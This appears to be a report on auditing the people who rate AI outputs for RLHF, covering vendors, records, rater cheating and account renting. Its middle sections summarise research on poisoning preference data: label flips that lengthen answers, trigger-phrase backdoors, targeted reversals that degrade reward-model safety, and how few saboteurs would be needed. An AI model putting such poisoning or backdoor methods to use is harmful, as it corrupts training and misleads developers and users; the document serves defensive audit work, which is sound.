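# Auditing the selection, training and checking of the people who rate AI systems

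## Who rates AI outputs, and why would an auditor check them?

A rater is a person a developer pays or asks to judge an AI system's outputs. The literature also calls raters evaluators, annotators, labelers and contractors. Developers train models on raters' judgments, and both developers and outside testers use such judgments to measure how good or safe a finished model is. If the ratings are biased, the model learns the bias, and an evaluation that relies on similar people may well miss it.

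Many people rate AI outputs, and their backgrounds and pay vary widely. OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document cited in Cox's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) describes companies that recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors for AI laboratories, sometimes for hundreds of dollars an hour. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America survey of 160 American data workers, found a median wage of $15 an hour. The rater pool of a dataset or evaluation is all the raters whose judgments go into it.

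### What raters do

In the most common task, the preference comparison, the rater sees two or more outputs and says which is better. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), developers usually train on these rankings and tend to keep scores, for instance from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), as supplementary data. The preferred answer may still be incorrect, because a rater who sees only wrong answers picks the least wrong one.

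Raters also write explanations of their choices, critiques of answers, or checklists that others use to grade those answers. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, rate and critique the replies, and watch for flattery and for the chatbot presenting itself as human.

Raters use the same skills to evaluate models. In safety evaluations they mark whether an output is harmful or breaks a policy, and in capability evaluations specialists judge whether a model has done a piece of professional work well. Training and evaluation can share a workforce. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) says that AI laboratories and ordinary companies use the same network of experts at Mercor, the rater-supply firm that Foody runs, both to train models and to evaluate them. An auditor would therefore want to know whether the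 people who grade a model also helped train it.

### One comparison, from rater to trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that raters would score highly. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes most of this process for an open dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA. The researchers took prompts that users had typed to chatbots and had two different models answer each one. Three to five raters then judged each pair independently. Each rater chose a whole number from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero, or declared neither response valid, and justified the choice in a sentence or two. Raters could search the web but could not use a language model.

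The team then discarded every pair that any rater had declared invalid. For each remaining pair, it kept the three ratings closest to one another and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points. Otherwise, it averaged the three and rounded the result. If five raters give −2, −2, −1, +1 and +3, the overall score is −2, a clear win for the first response, and the last two ratings have no influence on it. The score is the same whether those two raters were careless or had noticed an error that the other three missed.

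Pairs with a winner go on to train the reward model, which predicts how raters would score a new output. In the usual method, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) sets out, training minimises this quantity for each pair:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the response the rater preferred, y⁻ the response the rater rejected, and r the reward model's score. σ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that y⁺ is preferred. The loss is small when the reward model scores the preferred response well above the rejected one, and large when it scores the rejected one higher.

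*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives the total loss as a sum over all the examples. In its standard form, the sum has no variable for who the rater was, how long they looked or whether they meant the rating. A false rating swaps y⁺ and y⁻ but is otherwise counted in the same way as a true one.

A false rating can even change the reward model more than a true one. If the model already scores the better response 2 points higher, it predicts an 88% chance that a rater will prefer that response. At that point, the slope of the loss has a size of 0.12 for another true rating, which widens the gap, and 0.88 for a false rating, which narrows it.

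*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that training pushes the reward model's predicted win rates towards the win rates in the data. If honest raters prefer response A to response B nine times in ten, the gap between the two responses' reward scores settles near 2.2. If one rating in five flips at random, A wins only 74% of the time in the data, and the gap shrinks by more than half, to about 1.05, though A still ranks first. If the same number of false ratings were all on one topic, they could reverse the ranking there while the rest of the data looked normal.

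Last, the developer trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for departing too far from its behavior before this step. Because the reward model stands in for the raters here, the developer is training the language model toward whatever the reward model learned from them.

A larger dataset reduces only some rating errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) points out that independent errors around a stable judgment average out as ratings accumulate, but a bias in one direction does not. The paper focuses on strained or distressed raters, and its claim about them is a hypothesis without direct evidence. The statistical point applies to any error that many raters share.

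RLHF is also now only one part of this training. Lambert places it alongside instruction tuning, where a model learns to follow requests from worked examples, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics. Models now also make many of the comparisons that people once made. An audit of raters therefore covers one of several inputs to training, though an important one wherever no program can check the answer.

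### The chain from developer to rater, and who holds the records

Developers usually rely on a vendor, a company that recruits and manages raters for them. For the NVIDIA dataset, Scale AI supplied the raters for general, scientific and coding prompts, and Translated supplied the raters for prompts in languages other than English. Over 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part.

The choice of vendor may have affected the ratings. Scores from Scale AI's raters clustered near −2 and +2, while those from Translated's raters clustered near zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI, explicitly or implicitly, trained its raters to give stronger verdicts, but they add that the multilingual prompts may have been easier. An auditor would need the vendors' training materials to decide between the two explanations.

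According to Lambert, the buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions, and the ratings then arrive in weekly batches, typically over six weeks. The buyer expects to throw away more of the early batches than of the later ones. Lambert also reports repeated cases in which vendors delivered what they had contracted for only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

The chain is hard for a rater to see. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese report, follows a writer identified by the pseudonym Katya. One company's advertisement led her to Mercor, where an AI system interviewed her. Mercor then required a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer. Other workers reviewed her tasks, and her managers referred to the customer only as "the client".

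Those other workers are reviewers, who check, correct or reject what raters submit. Cox obtained instructions for contractors in this role. Their duties include catching raters who use AI to do the work.

Records tend to stay where the work happens. The table gives the likely division, though contracts can change it.

| Party | Records it is placed to hold | What it may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Prompts, outputs, agreed instructions, ratings as delivered, filtering rules, reward-model results | Raters' identities, interview and test results, work that the vendor rejected before delivery |
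| Vendor | Applications, interviews, background checks, training and test results, monitoring data, pay, task assignments | How the developer filtered and used the ratings |
| Reviewer | Corrections, comments, reasons for suspicion | The rater's history on other projects |
| Rater | Messages, pay slips, first-hand knowledge of deadlines and instructions | The client's name, the purpose of the work, the fate of the ratings |

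To check whether a qualified person, working from the current instructions, gave a particular rating, an auditor must match the vendor's file on the person with the developer's record of the rating. That requires a rater identifier that both companies kept. The ideal document is a label log, which records who gave each rating, when, under which instructions, and who changed it. The datasets open to outside analysts contain much less. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that timestamps are often available and rater identifiers only sometimes, while logs of which tasks went to whom are often missing.

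### The audit items of 2023

Casper and colleagues drew up a list of details that companies should disclose, to the public or to auditors, when they use RLHF to train models for high-stakes or safety-critical uses. Two of the items concern raters directly:

- how the company selected and trained its raters, as information about the risk of their being "malicious, unrepresentative, or incapable";
- what the company did for quality assurance while it collected feedback, and how consistent different raters were with one another.

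The first item is mostly about the rater pool before work begins, and the second about what happens once work is under way. A developer could do well on one and badly on the other. Carefully recruited raters can still tire, and raters who agree closely may all have learned the same mistake.

The choice of raters alone can also shape the ratings. Casper and colleagues observe that OpenAI, in work published in 2022, chose raters partly for their agreement with its researchers, so the data would tend to reflect the researchers' views. Other entries on the list concern raters less directly: how the company chose the examples for rating, what type of feedback it collected, and whether it treated disagreement as noise when it fitted the reward model.

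The list contains only headings, without thresholds, sample sizes or a set format, and leaves detailed policy to later work. A developer could answer the first item with one vague paragraph and claim to have complied.

### Malicious, unrepresentative, incapable, or merely careless

Casper and colleagues name the three risks and illustrate them without giving formal definitions. The definitions below follow their examples.

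A malicious rater gives ratings they believe are false in order to change the model. For example, they might rate the harmful answer higher whenever a certain trigger phrase appears in the prompt, so that the finished model misbehaves when given that phrase. Deliberately corrupting training data like this is called poisoning. A malicious rater can be highly skilled and attentive, so a test of ability would not expose a competent saboteur.

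An incapable rater tries to judge an output but cannot tell whether it is good. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors. They had unlimited time, so time pressure cannot explain the result.

Unrepresentativeness is a property of the whole rater pool, measured against the population the developer claims to speak for. OpenAI reported that roughly half of one pool were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and roughly half were aged 25 to 34. Even if each of those people rated honestly and well, the pool would be a poor basis for a claim about users worldwide. Fixing this does not require perfectly balanced individuals. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) argue that balance can come from combining people who each hold a distinct position, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a philosophical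 paper that shares its main title with Lambert's book.

Carelessness differs from all of these. A careless rater is able to judge the item and wishes the model no harm, but does not make the effort. A clear case is someone who is paid a fixed sum per example and clicks through without reading the second answer.

The same rater can be both careless and malicious. One contractor told Cox of sometimes choosing at random and sometimes deliberately choosing the worst answer. The fault may also lie with the people who manage the raters. In the Communications Workers of America survey, 87% of respondents said that they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training, and more than half of those who worked to a time estimate felt that it was often too short for accurate work. The survey was small and the union has a stake in the matter, so it is weak evidence of how common these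 problems are, but it gives an auditor enough reason to check the schedule before blaming the rater.

A rater may also have no settled opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up a preference on the spot. When they removed highly inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Choosing which raters to keep can therefore change which content is labelled harmful, though the new labels are not necessarily right. This is probably the most direct reason to check the raters.

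### What different auditors can see

In an audit, an auditor examines records and practices against a stated standard and reports whether they meet it. The standard can be the developer's own claim. For example, Wang and colleagues state that raters of code needed work experience in software engineering, and an auditor could check that claim against the records.

The developer's staff carry out an internal audit. They can inspect the ratings, the instructions and the discarded batches, and can retrain a reward model without a suspect rater's data to see what changes. They can see only as much of the vendor's recruitment files as the contract allows, and they report to people who want the product released.

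In a contracted audit, the developer hires an outsider and grants access under confidentiality. Casper and colleagues favour this kind of private disclosure where publication would reveal details that others could misuse. The agreement that sets the audit's scope determines whether the outsider can draw a sample of ratings, trace each one to a person at the vendor and interview some of the raters, or sees only a selection prepared by the client. That agreement is therefore the first document to read.

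A public audit uses material anyone can obtain: papers, released datasets, disclosures the law requires of companies, and the accounts of workers and journalists. For the NVIDIA dataset, an outsider can read the guidelines and filtering rules and analyse the ratings, but cannot confirm from these that a given rater of code ever worked as an engineer. Much less is available about commercial models, and Cox had to rely on leaked documents and a person who works with the prompts. Lambert adds that outsiders can do little to check whether a model's behaviour matches the instructions its raters received, because companies keep that part of the process closed. The public auditor has one advantage over the other two, since anyone who doubts the finding can repeat the work with the same material.

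## How often do raters cheat, and how much false rating changes a model?

Some raters certainly cheat, but it is much less clear how many. In September 2026 Cox reported that vendors had dismissed contractors on OpenAI projects for using AI to do their work. One contractor said this happens "all the time" and that vendors had caught "tons" of people in a group of thousands. Another admitted to using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Two of Cox's sources had worked for Mercor, which said its contracts forbid the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone once it confirms they have used one.

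The contractor who admitted to sometimes picking the worst answer was a fourth person, who had worked on models for various AI companies. Cox does not tie this account to OpenAI. The contractor wanted to sabotage the training but doubted that these choices made much difference, because "hundreds of other people" were rating too.

Anonymous testimony, supported here by Mercor's statement, can show that raters cheat but not how often. "Tons" of people in a group of thousands might be 1% or 20%. The dismissals include only the people whom reviewers caught, and perhaps some innocent ones, since reviewers judge partly by writing style and speed. Journalists also hear from people who choose to contact them, and disaffected raters may be more likely to do so. The sabotage account shows that a rater can have a motive to do harm without anyone paying them, but Cox could have found such a person whether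 one rater in a hundred behaves this way or one in fifty thousand. An auditor with the vendor's records could estimate the rate better by dividing confirmed cases by the number of raters active in the same period, then rechecking a random sample of the raters whom nobody had accused.

### Spam on a Google project

Futurism, drawing on internal Scale AI documents obtained by the magazine Inc., describes a program called "Bulba Experts" that helped train Google's AI systems. The contributors were supposed to be experts in their fields, but between March 2023 and April 2024 many submitted what the documents call spam: gibberish, false information and reasoning written by a GPT model. In many cases the spammers were still paid.

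Internal files are better evidence than recollection. The detail about pay is useful to an auditor because a payment record evidently does not show that anyone judged the work acceptable. But Futurism gives no figure for the share of contributors or submissions involved, and the examples concern written work more than preference comparisons.

### AI use among crowd workers

The measured rates come from crowd workers, who do short online tasks for many clients. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave 250 Americans a short survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, and recorded their typing, pasting and switching between browser tabs. They counted someone as an AI user if AI had apparently helped write at least one free-text answer. AI users made up under 10% of the respondents from Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants, and over 80% of those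 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a general marketplace for small tasks.

Every participant had an approval rate above 98% on their platform, so a good record there did not screen out AI use. The pay was $15 an hour, the same as the median in the Communications Workers of America survey of data workers. The researchers detected no AI use among 50 Prolific participants whom they had asked not to use it. That is encouraging, but if the true rate were 5%, a group of 50 would still show no cases about one time in thirteen.

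A second study, *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, found a similar rate on Prolific. It analysed keystrokes from 928 participants between May and July 2025 and concluded that about 9% had submitted answers from AI or another outside source, despite measures to deter this. Those participants scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others, so a test of ability would have favoured them.

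Other estimates fall between those for the two platforms. Xu and Malkin cite Veselovsky and colleagues, who found that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model to summarise text, and another study in which 34% of participants in an online survey admitted to using one. The estimates vary partly because platforms and tasks differ, and partly because the teams counted different things. None of the teams had a definite record of who had used AI.

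*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 58 had used crowd workers to evaluate model outputs, which is a rater's job. Forty-four of the 100 had seen AI-written answers in their data. A single suspicious response would be enough for a researcher to count, so this figure doesn't measure the share of answers that were AI-written. It probably understates how many projects were affected, because the figure was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience, and the less experienced may have missed AI-written answers. Six of the 44 kept the suspect answers in their data without special treatment. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted to using AI to fill in parts of this survey.

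None of these rates applies directly to the rater pools of AI developers. The studies looked for AI use in written answers, but a preference comparison may need only a click, and a rater can ask a chatbot which response is better without pasting its reply anywhere. Vendors, unlike survey researchers, can also threaten raters with the loss of steady work, which may discourage cheating. On the other hand, AI agents that can operate a web browser on their own were not widely available when Xu and Malkin collected their data, and none of their participants used one. As a tentative starting assumption for a vetted pool working under a ban on AI, a rate near the Prolific figure seems more reasonable than one near the Mechanical Turk figure.

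If 9% of raters submitted a chatbot's verdicts as their own, 9,000 of every 100,000 comparisons would come from a machine. Many of those might be correct, but they would share the chatbot's biases, which a larger dataset would not remove.

### What false ratings do in experiments

To measure the effect of deliberately false ratings, researchers corrupt a small share of a public dataset of comparisons, train a model on the altered dataset and compare it with a model trained on the original. A program makes the changes, so the experiments involve no dishonest people. Most of the experiments use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

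In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) used the full RLHF process, with a reward model, to train LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on about 330,000 comparisons. Their method, RankPoison, reversed 5% of the comparisons to make answers longer, which would raise costs because companies commonly charge by length. The poisoned model gave a longer answer than the clean model on 73% of prompts; two equally wordy models would each give the longer answer about half the time. Reversing the same number of comparisons, chosen by a cruder method, raised the figure to only 57%. Average length rose from 63 to 86 tokens (words or fragments of words), and the share of answers that a separate model classed as harmful rose from 7.4% to 9.9%. The simulated attacker could read the whole dataset and had a reward model trained on honest ratings.

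Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, tested the same attack on three models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. When 5% of comparisons were false, answers became on average 25% to 44% longer on a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons, and 55% to 163% longer on one of about 161,000. Answers still became longer after the researchers removed 8% to 13% of the false comparisons from the smaller dataset and 20% to 30% from the larger, though the effect weakened on the larger dataset. At best, this lowered the share of false ratings the attack needed from 5% to 3.5%. The share they could remove tended to increase with the size of the dataset, which is evidence against the idea that a large dataset is protection in itself.

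Like a real rater, the attacker in this experiment could change only which response won, but could see every label in the dataset. Kusaka and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory assumes exact knowledge of the reward model's structure and a training process that finds the best possible fit.

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) gives the attacker more power than a rater has. It tested 22 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. The first set of experiments altered 3% of the data so that a model would mention a chosen brand or political topic whenever a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. This required editing the prompts and rewriting the winning responses, which someone who only compares outputs cannot do. The attacker also needed access to the dataset and to a capable language model for the rewriting.

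Averaged over four targets, the trigger raised the rate of mentions by less than 1 percentage point in the most resistant model and by about 82 points in the most vulnerable. Larger models were not reliably safer. Within one family, the increase rose from 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 78 at 14 billion, then fell to 54 at 32 billion. One model's increase went from 5 points to 97 when only the trigger phrase was changed. Without the trigger, most of the poisoned models behaved almost exactly like clean ones.

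In a second set of experiments, Fu and colleagues reversed the winner in 5% of the comparisons and added the trigger to those prompts. When the trigger appeared, scores for helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points depending on the model, while scores for honesty fell by less than 12. False data can also affect cases that the attacker did not include. One model trained to misbehave when the prompt gave the year as 2024 or 2025 did so for 2026 and 2027 as well, although neither year had appeared in its training data.

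Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially alter a model. Their own measurements support this less well at the lowest shares. They varied the share from 0.01% to 5% in the brand experiment and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of how often the model mentioned the target. For one model with 8 billion parameters and the target "Tesla", the line is

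log f = 143.37 r − 7.41,

where f is the frequency of mentions and r the poisoned share of the data. If the logarithm is natural, f is about 0.06% with no poisoned data, 0.12% at a share of 0.5%, and 4.5% at 3%. On all six of their published lines, a share of 0.5% multiplies the frequency by no more than 2.5. Most of the damage in this experiment arrives well above half a percent.

A different experiment did find a large effect at that level. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety comparisons, after reversing some that were chosen either at random or by a simulated attacker. The attacker had the whole dataset and could inspect the inner workings of a reward model trained on it. The scores below are percentages on the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model prefers the right response.

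| Share reversed | Comparisons reversed (approx.) | 1B model, random | 1B model, targeted | 3B model, random | 3B model, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| 0.5% | 510 | 93.2 | 83.1 | 94.7 | 86.9 |
| 1% | 1,020 | 91.9 | 79.7 | 94.5 | 84.2 |
| 2.5% | 2,550 | 92.0 | 78.1 | 93.9 | 82.2 |
| 5% | 5,100 | 92.8 | 71.8 | 93.9 | 75.1 |

About 510 targeted reversals raised the smaller model's error rate from roughly 8% to 17%. Ten times as many random reversals barely changed its safety score.

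Random errors at 5% did, however, cut the smaller model's score for ordinary chat from 89.4 to 84.1, while the score with targeted reversals was 91.3. A developer who checked only general quality would have missed the targeted reversals, even though they would have noticed the random errors. Shi and colleagues did not train a language model with these reward models, so the effect on a chatbot's behaviour is unknown.

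### A lower limit, and a defence

The contractor's point about hundreds of other raters has a mathematical counterpart. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied DPO in a simplified model, where the probability of each response depends on a weighted sum of fixed features. For an attacker who wants to move the model to a particular target, they proved that the number of reversed comparisons K must satisfy

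K ≥ (‖g‖ − ε) / 2β.

Here ‖g‖ measures how strongly the honest data pull the model away from the attacker's target, ε is how much of that pull the attacker can tolerate, and 2β is the most that reversing one rating can reduce it. The pull adds up over the comparisons, so the more honest ratings contradict the target, the more false ones the attacker needs. The paper also gives conditions under which no attack of a given size can succeed, whatever method the attacker uses.

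The same researchers showed that small attacks can work in this setting. They reversed 7 of 50 comparisons in one test and 10 of 401 in another (14% and about 2.5%), and the trained model came close to the attacker's target. The attacker knew the full dataset and the training method. The researchers also chose a set of reversals first and defined the target as the result those reversals would produce. The tests therefore show that an informed attacker can find a small successful set when one exists, but not that one exists for every aim a saboteur might have.

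A later paper by Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, presents a defence against deliberately false ratings. Earlier robust training methods mostly address random errors, and one of these, rDPO, made little difference when Fu and colleagues tried it against deliberate poisoning. The new method removes, or gives less weight to, the comparisons that could do the most damage if they were false, without trying to identify which ones are false. Yang, Xu and Lai prove a limit on how far the trained model can then drift. Their proofs cover only the simplified model, but they also ran preliminary tests on small, more realistic networks.

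Most of the comparisons the defence discards will be honest. The developer also has to give it an upper limit on the number of false ratings. If that limit is too low, the guarantee no longer applies, and if it is too high, the developer discards good data unnecessarily. Auditing the raters is one way to set a defensible limit.

### How many raters would it take?

Suppose an attack needs 0.5% of 100,000 comparisons to be false, and each rater handles 500 comparisons, with one rater per comparison:

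0.005 × 100,000 = 500 false comparisons

500 ÷ 500 = 1 rater

So one person in a pool of 200 could supply all the false ratings by lying every time. Reaching the 3% share in PoisonBench would take 6 such raters, and the 5% in RankPoison would take 10. If raters lied only one time in ten to avoid notice, it would take ten of them to supply as many false ratings as one who always lies.

One rater is the minimum an attack would need, though, and that figure is probably misleading. In the *SAFER* experiment, the attacker could pick any 510 of 102,000 comparisons, whereas a rater has to take whatever the vendor assigns. If the vendor assigns comparisons at random, a rater who sees 500 of 100,000 will get, on average, only two or three of the 500 an attacker would choose. A lone saboteur could still do some harm with the comparisons they receive, but could not carry out the attack that Shi and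 colleagues measured.

The contractor picked the worst answer on whatever task came up, which looks much more like the random condition in that experiment. When 0.5% of comparisons were reversed at random, neither reward model's safety score changed by as much as one point. The contractor was probably right to doubt that this kind of sabotage by one person mattered much.

Having several raters judge each comparison protects against dishonest raters less than one might expect. Suppose three raters judge each comparison, the majority decides, and an honest rater is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. Three honest raters then produce a wrong label 10.4% of the time. If one of the three always chooses the wrong answer, the label is wrong unless both of the others are right, so it is wrong 36% of the time. Over 500 comparisons, the dishonest rater adds about 128 wrong labels. With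 a single rater per comparison, they would have added 400, since an honest rater would have got 100 wrong anyway. It therefore takes about three dishonest raters to do the same damage, but the pool is also three times as large, at 600 people, so the dishonest share needed is still about 0.5%. Overlap helps more with detection, because a dishonest rater keeps disagreeing with colleagues.

### From the laboratory to a real rater pool

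The attacks would be harder in practice than they were in these experiments, for several reasons. The attackers knew the dataset and usually the training method. Nobody reviewed the false ratings, and unlike the NVIDIA team, the experimenters did not discard early batches or filter out comparisons on which raters disagreed. Preference training was also the last step before the test, whereas a commercial developer may train the model further and will normally test it before release. Fu and colleagues, for instance, introduced their poisoned data only at the preference stage and measured the effect straight afterwards.

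The largest model in any of these experiments had 32 billion parameters, and the results at the 0.5% level come from reward models with at most 3 billion. The leading commercial models are probably far larger. Fu and colleagues found that vulnerability rose with size in some of the model families they tested and fell in others, so there is no good reason to assume that a larger model would be either safer or more exposed.

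Other features of real rating work make sabotage easier. Raters can talk to each other and could coordinate without the vendor's permission. The contractors Cox describes already use shared Slack channels to ask whether a piece of work looks AI-generated. Some contractors also write prompts or responses, which gives them powers closer to those Fu and colleagues gave their attacker.

False ratings concentrated on one topic seem the most worrying, because the protection that honest raters provide depends on how many of them judge the same kind of material. If 2,000 of the 100,000 comparisons concern drug doses and are split equally among the only four raters qualified to judge them, one dishonest rater in that group supplies a quarter of the human judgments the reward model learns from about drug doses, but only 0.5% of the dataset. An auditor who calculates each rater's share of the whole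 dataset would see nothing unusual, and should also calculate it for each topic.

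## Which recruitment records show who the raters are?

Calculating one rater's share of a dataset only makes sense if each account belongs to one person and that person does the rating. An auditor checks both assumptions against the recruitment file, the records a vendor keeps from the job advertisement until the rater leaves. The file also holds the evidence for the developer's claims about the raters' skills.

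### Advertisements, eligibility rules and contracts

The job advertisement and its eligibility rules determine who could have joined the pool, so they mainly help auditors judge whether the raters are representative. Without a copy, auditors can't tell which population the applicants came from. If the vendor didn't keep one, another company may have it. According to 凤凰网, Katya found Mercor through an advertisement from another firm, Crossing Hurdles, which offered copywriting work from $45 an hour.

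A vendor's job advertisements can make its workforce look more expert than the work requires. Eastern Eye reports that Scale AI's platform Outlier often attracts people with backgrounds in medicine, economics or science by promising skilled work, but several workers described scraping Facebook and Instagram and tagging individuals. An auditor should compare the advertisements with the tasks people actually did. Outsiders can also collect advertisements. Arends and Cleary found hundreds, sometimes thousands, of LinkedIn postings in South Africa for "AI Tutors" or "AI Trainers" at the platform Mindrift, though the number of postings is weak evidence of how many people it hired.

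Eligibility rules can also change the pool for reasons unrelated to skill. To curb cheating, Scale AI has barred users in some countries from projects, according to Business Insider's *AI training is booming*. Such a rule also excludes every honest rater in those countries. The auditor needs the date of each rule before comparing the pool with a target population.

The contract between developer and vendor affects every risk, because it sets the qualifications the vendor must supply, whether it may subcontract, and how long it must keep records. Without terms on subcontracting and retention, some ratings may come from people the vendor never recruited, and the evidence may be gone. The vendor Appen said in a reply published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (BHRRC) that it deletes all data after delivering it to the client. In the same reply, it cited login records to dispute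 a worker's claim of being locked out. Appen therefore seems to keep login records after it deletes the work, which an auditor would have to get from the client. A contract can be written after the event, so its date and terms should match the first invoices and deliveries.

### Identity checks and rented accounts

The identity check links the other records in the file to a specific person. Without it, a rater dismissed for sabotage can return under another name, and one person can hold several accounts. A missing check suggests that the vendor prioritized recruiting quickly.

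The most common way to defeat the check may be for a real person to pass it and then let someone else do the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes an undercover investigation of Facebook and WhatsApp groups that trade in accounts, most often Outlier's. Outlier bases pay on what is customary in each country, so a European or American account is worth more than a Kenyan or Indian one. The owner supplies a real phone number and identity document. The hidden worker connects through a residential proxy, which makes internet traffic appear to come from a home in the owner's country and is harder to detect than an ordinary VPN.

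In one test, a man with a Kenyan phone number began to open an Outlier account using a reporter's Spanish number. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for photo ID. In another, they offered 40% of an account's earnings to anyone who would do the work, and six people in Kenya responded. One showed them a Canadian account and said its owner gave him half. On an account paying $35 an hour, the rate one seller advertised, a 40% share would give the worker $14 and the owner $21.

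A seller took $100 from AlgorithmWatch for an account, demanded another $50 and delivered nothing, so some of this market is fraud against buyers. The evidence that hidden workers complete real tasks is their own statements and screenshots. Internal documents reported by Business Insider support it by showing that Scale AI has fought duplicate accounts, fraudulent accounts and VPN misuse for years. Neither source estimates how common the practice is. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification before starting work and that it investigates suspicious accounts, but it did not directly answer whether it could be certain who performs the tasks.

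The country, degree and test result on file describe somebody other than the hidden worker, who may still be honest and very capable. If the vendor removes a bad worker, that worker can rent another account. An auditor cannot detect the arrangement from the sign-up record, because every document in it is genuine. The auditor has to look at later records of repeated face checks, devices used to log in under several names, and payment accounts that several raters share. A shared device isn't proof of organised fraud, since families sometimes work on one account.

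### Proof of expertise, and interviews run by AI

Proof of expertise helps show whether raters are capable of the work. It might be a licence number that someone looked up, a degree confirmed by the university, or a reference from an employer. If the file contains only a CV, the vendor has probably taken the candidate's word about their expertise.

Identity checks alone do not show whether raters are qualified. *Journalist response platform plays ‘whack-a-mole’ against AI deluge of PR content* (Waugh, 2026) reports that Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with expert sources, banned hundreds of agencies, executives and supposed experts. Some appeared not to exist, and a passport check would stop many of these. It would not stop others, who were real people offering opinions outside their field.

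Companies that sell investors access to specialists have a similar problem. Hoffman (2026) describes in *Demand for AI experts brings deepfakes and chatbot impostors* how these expert networks are adding identity checks and questions designed to trip up AI avatars. Neither article concerns raters or shows how common impostors are in rating work. But AI vendors also recruit specialists remotely and in large numbers, so the same tricks could work on them.

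Vendors have also automated the interview. 凤凰网 reports that Mercor's AI interviewer asked Katya questions specific to her CV. Such questions can expose a candidate who doesn't know what their CV contains, but a well-prepared liar could pass, and so could someone reading a chatbot's answers from a second screen. The auditor should ask for the recording, the scoring rule and the share of interviews that a person reviewed. The auditor could also have a few specialists rescore a random sample of interviews without knowing who passed.

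### The screening test, and OpenAI's version in 2022

To check whether a screening test kept out people who cannot do the job, the auditor needs the questions, the answer key, the pass mark, and every candidate's answers, including those of candidates who failed. If the vendor did not record the pass mark, the auditor cannot tell whether the vendor lowered it when short of people. Candidates can cheat by sharing answers, asking a chatbot or sending someone else to take the test. Unlimited retakes also weaken any test, since someone with a 20% chance of passing by luck has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts.

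A screening test for raters can shape a model, as with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe hiring 40 contractors based on their results in a screening test. Casper and colleagues observed that OpenAI selected these raters partly for their agreement with its researchers.

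Agreement with the researchers measures skill reasonably well on items with a clear answer, but on matters of judgement it selects for people who share the researchers' opinions. Suppose a test has 14 clear items and 6 matters of judgement, and a candidate must match the researchers on 17 of the 20. Someone who gets every clear item right but shares the researchers' opinion on only two of the other six scores 16 and fails. Someone who gets three clear items wrong but shares all six opinions scores 17 and passes. An auditor who has the answer sheets can score the two kinds of item separately and see which opinions the failed candidates held.

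An auditor can learn a good deal from the published account, including the number of raters and the existence of the test. Ouyang and colleagues also say that their method fits the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the raters and researchers. An auditor can even roughly estimate each rater's influence. The data for the reward model covered about 33,000 prompts. If the 40 raters had split those equally, with one rater per prompt, each would have supplied 2.5% of the rankings, or five times the share of false ratings that did such damage in the *SAFER* experiment.

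OpenAI's raters also did most of the evaluation, and they preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. Raters chosen for sharing the researchers' views might well like a model trained towards those views. To test for this, the researchers asked a second group, who had produced no training data. They preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This is more independent evidence if OpenAI hired the second group without the test it gave the first, because people who had passed the same test would share the first group's leanings. Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and say that cases where people disagree about the right behaviour need more work.

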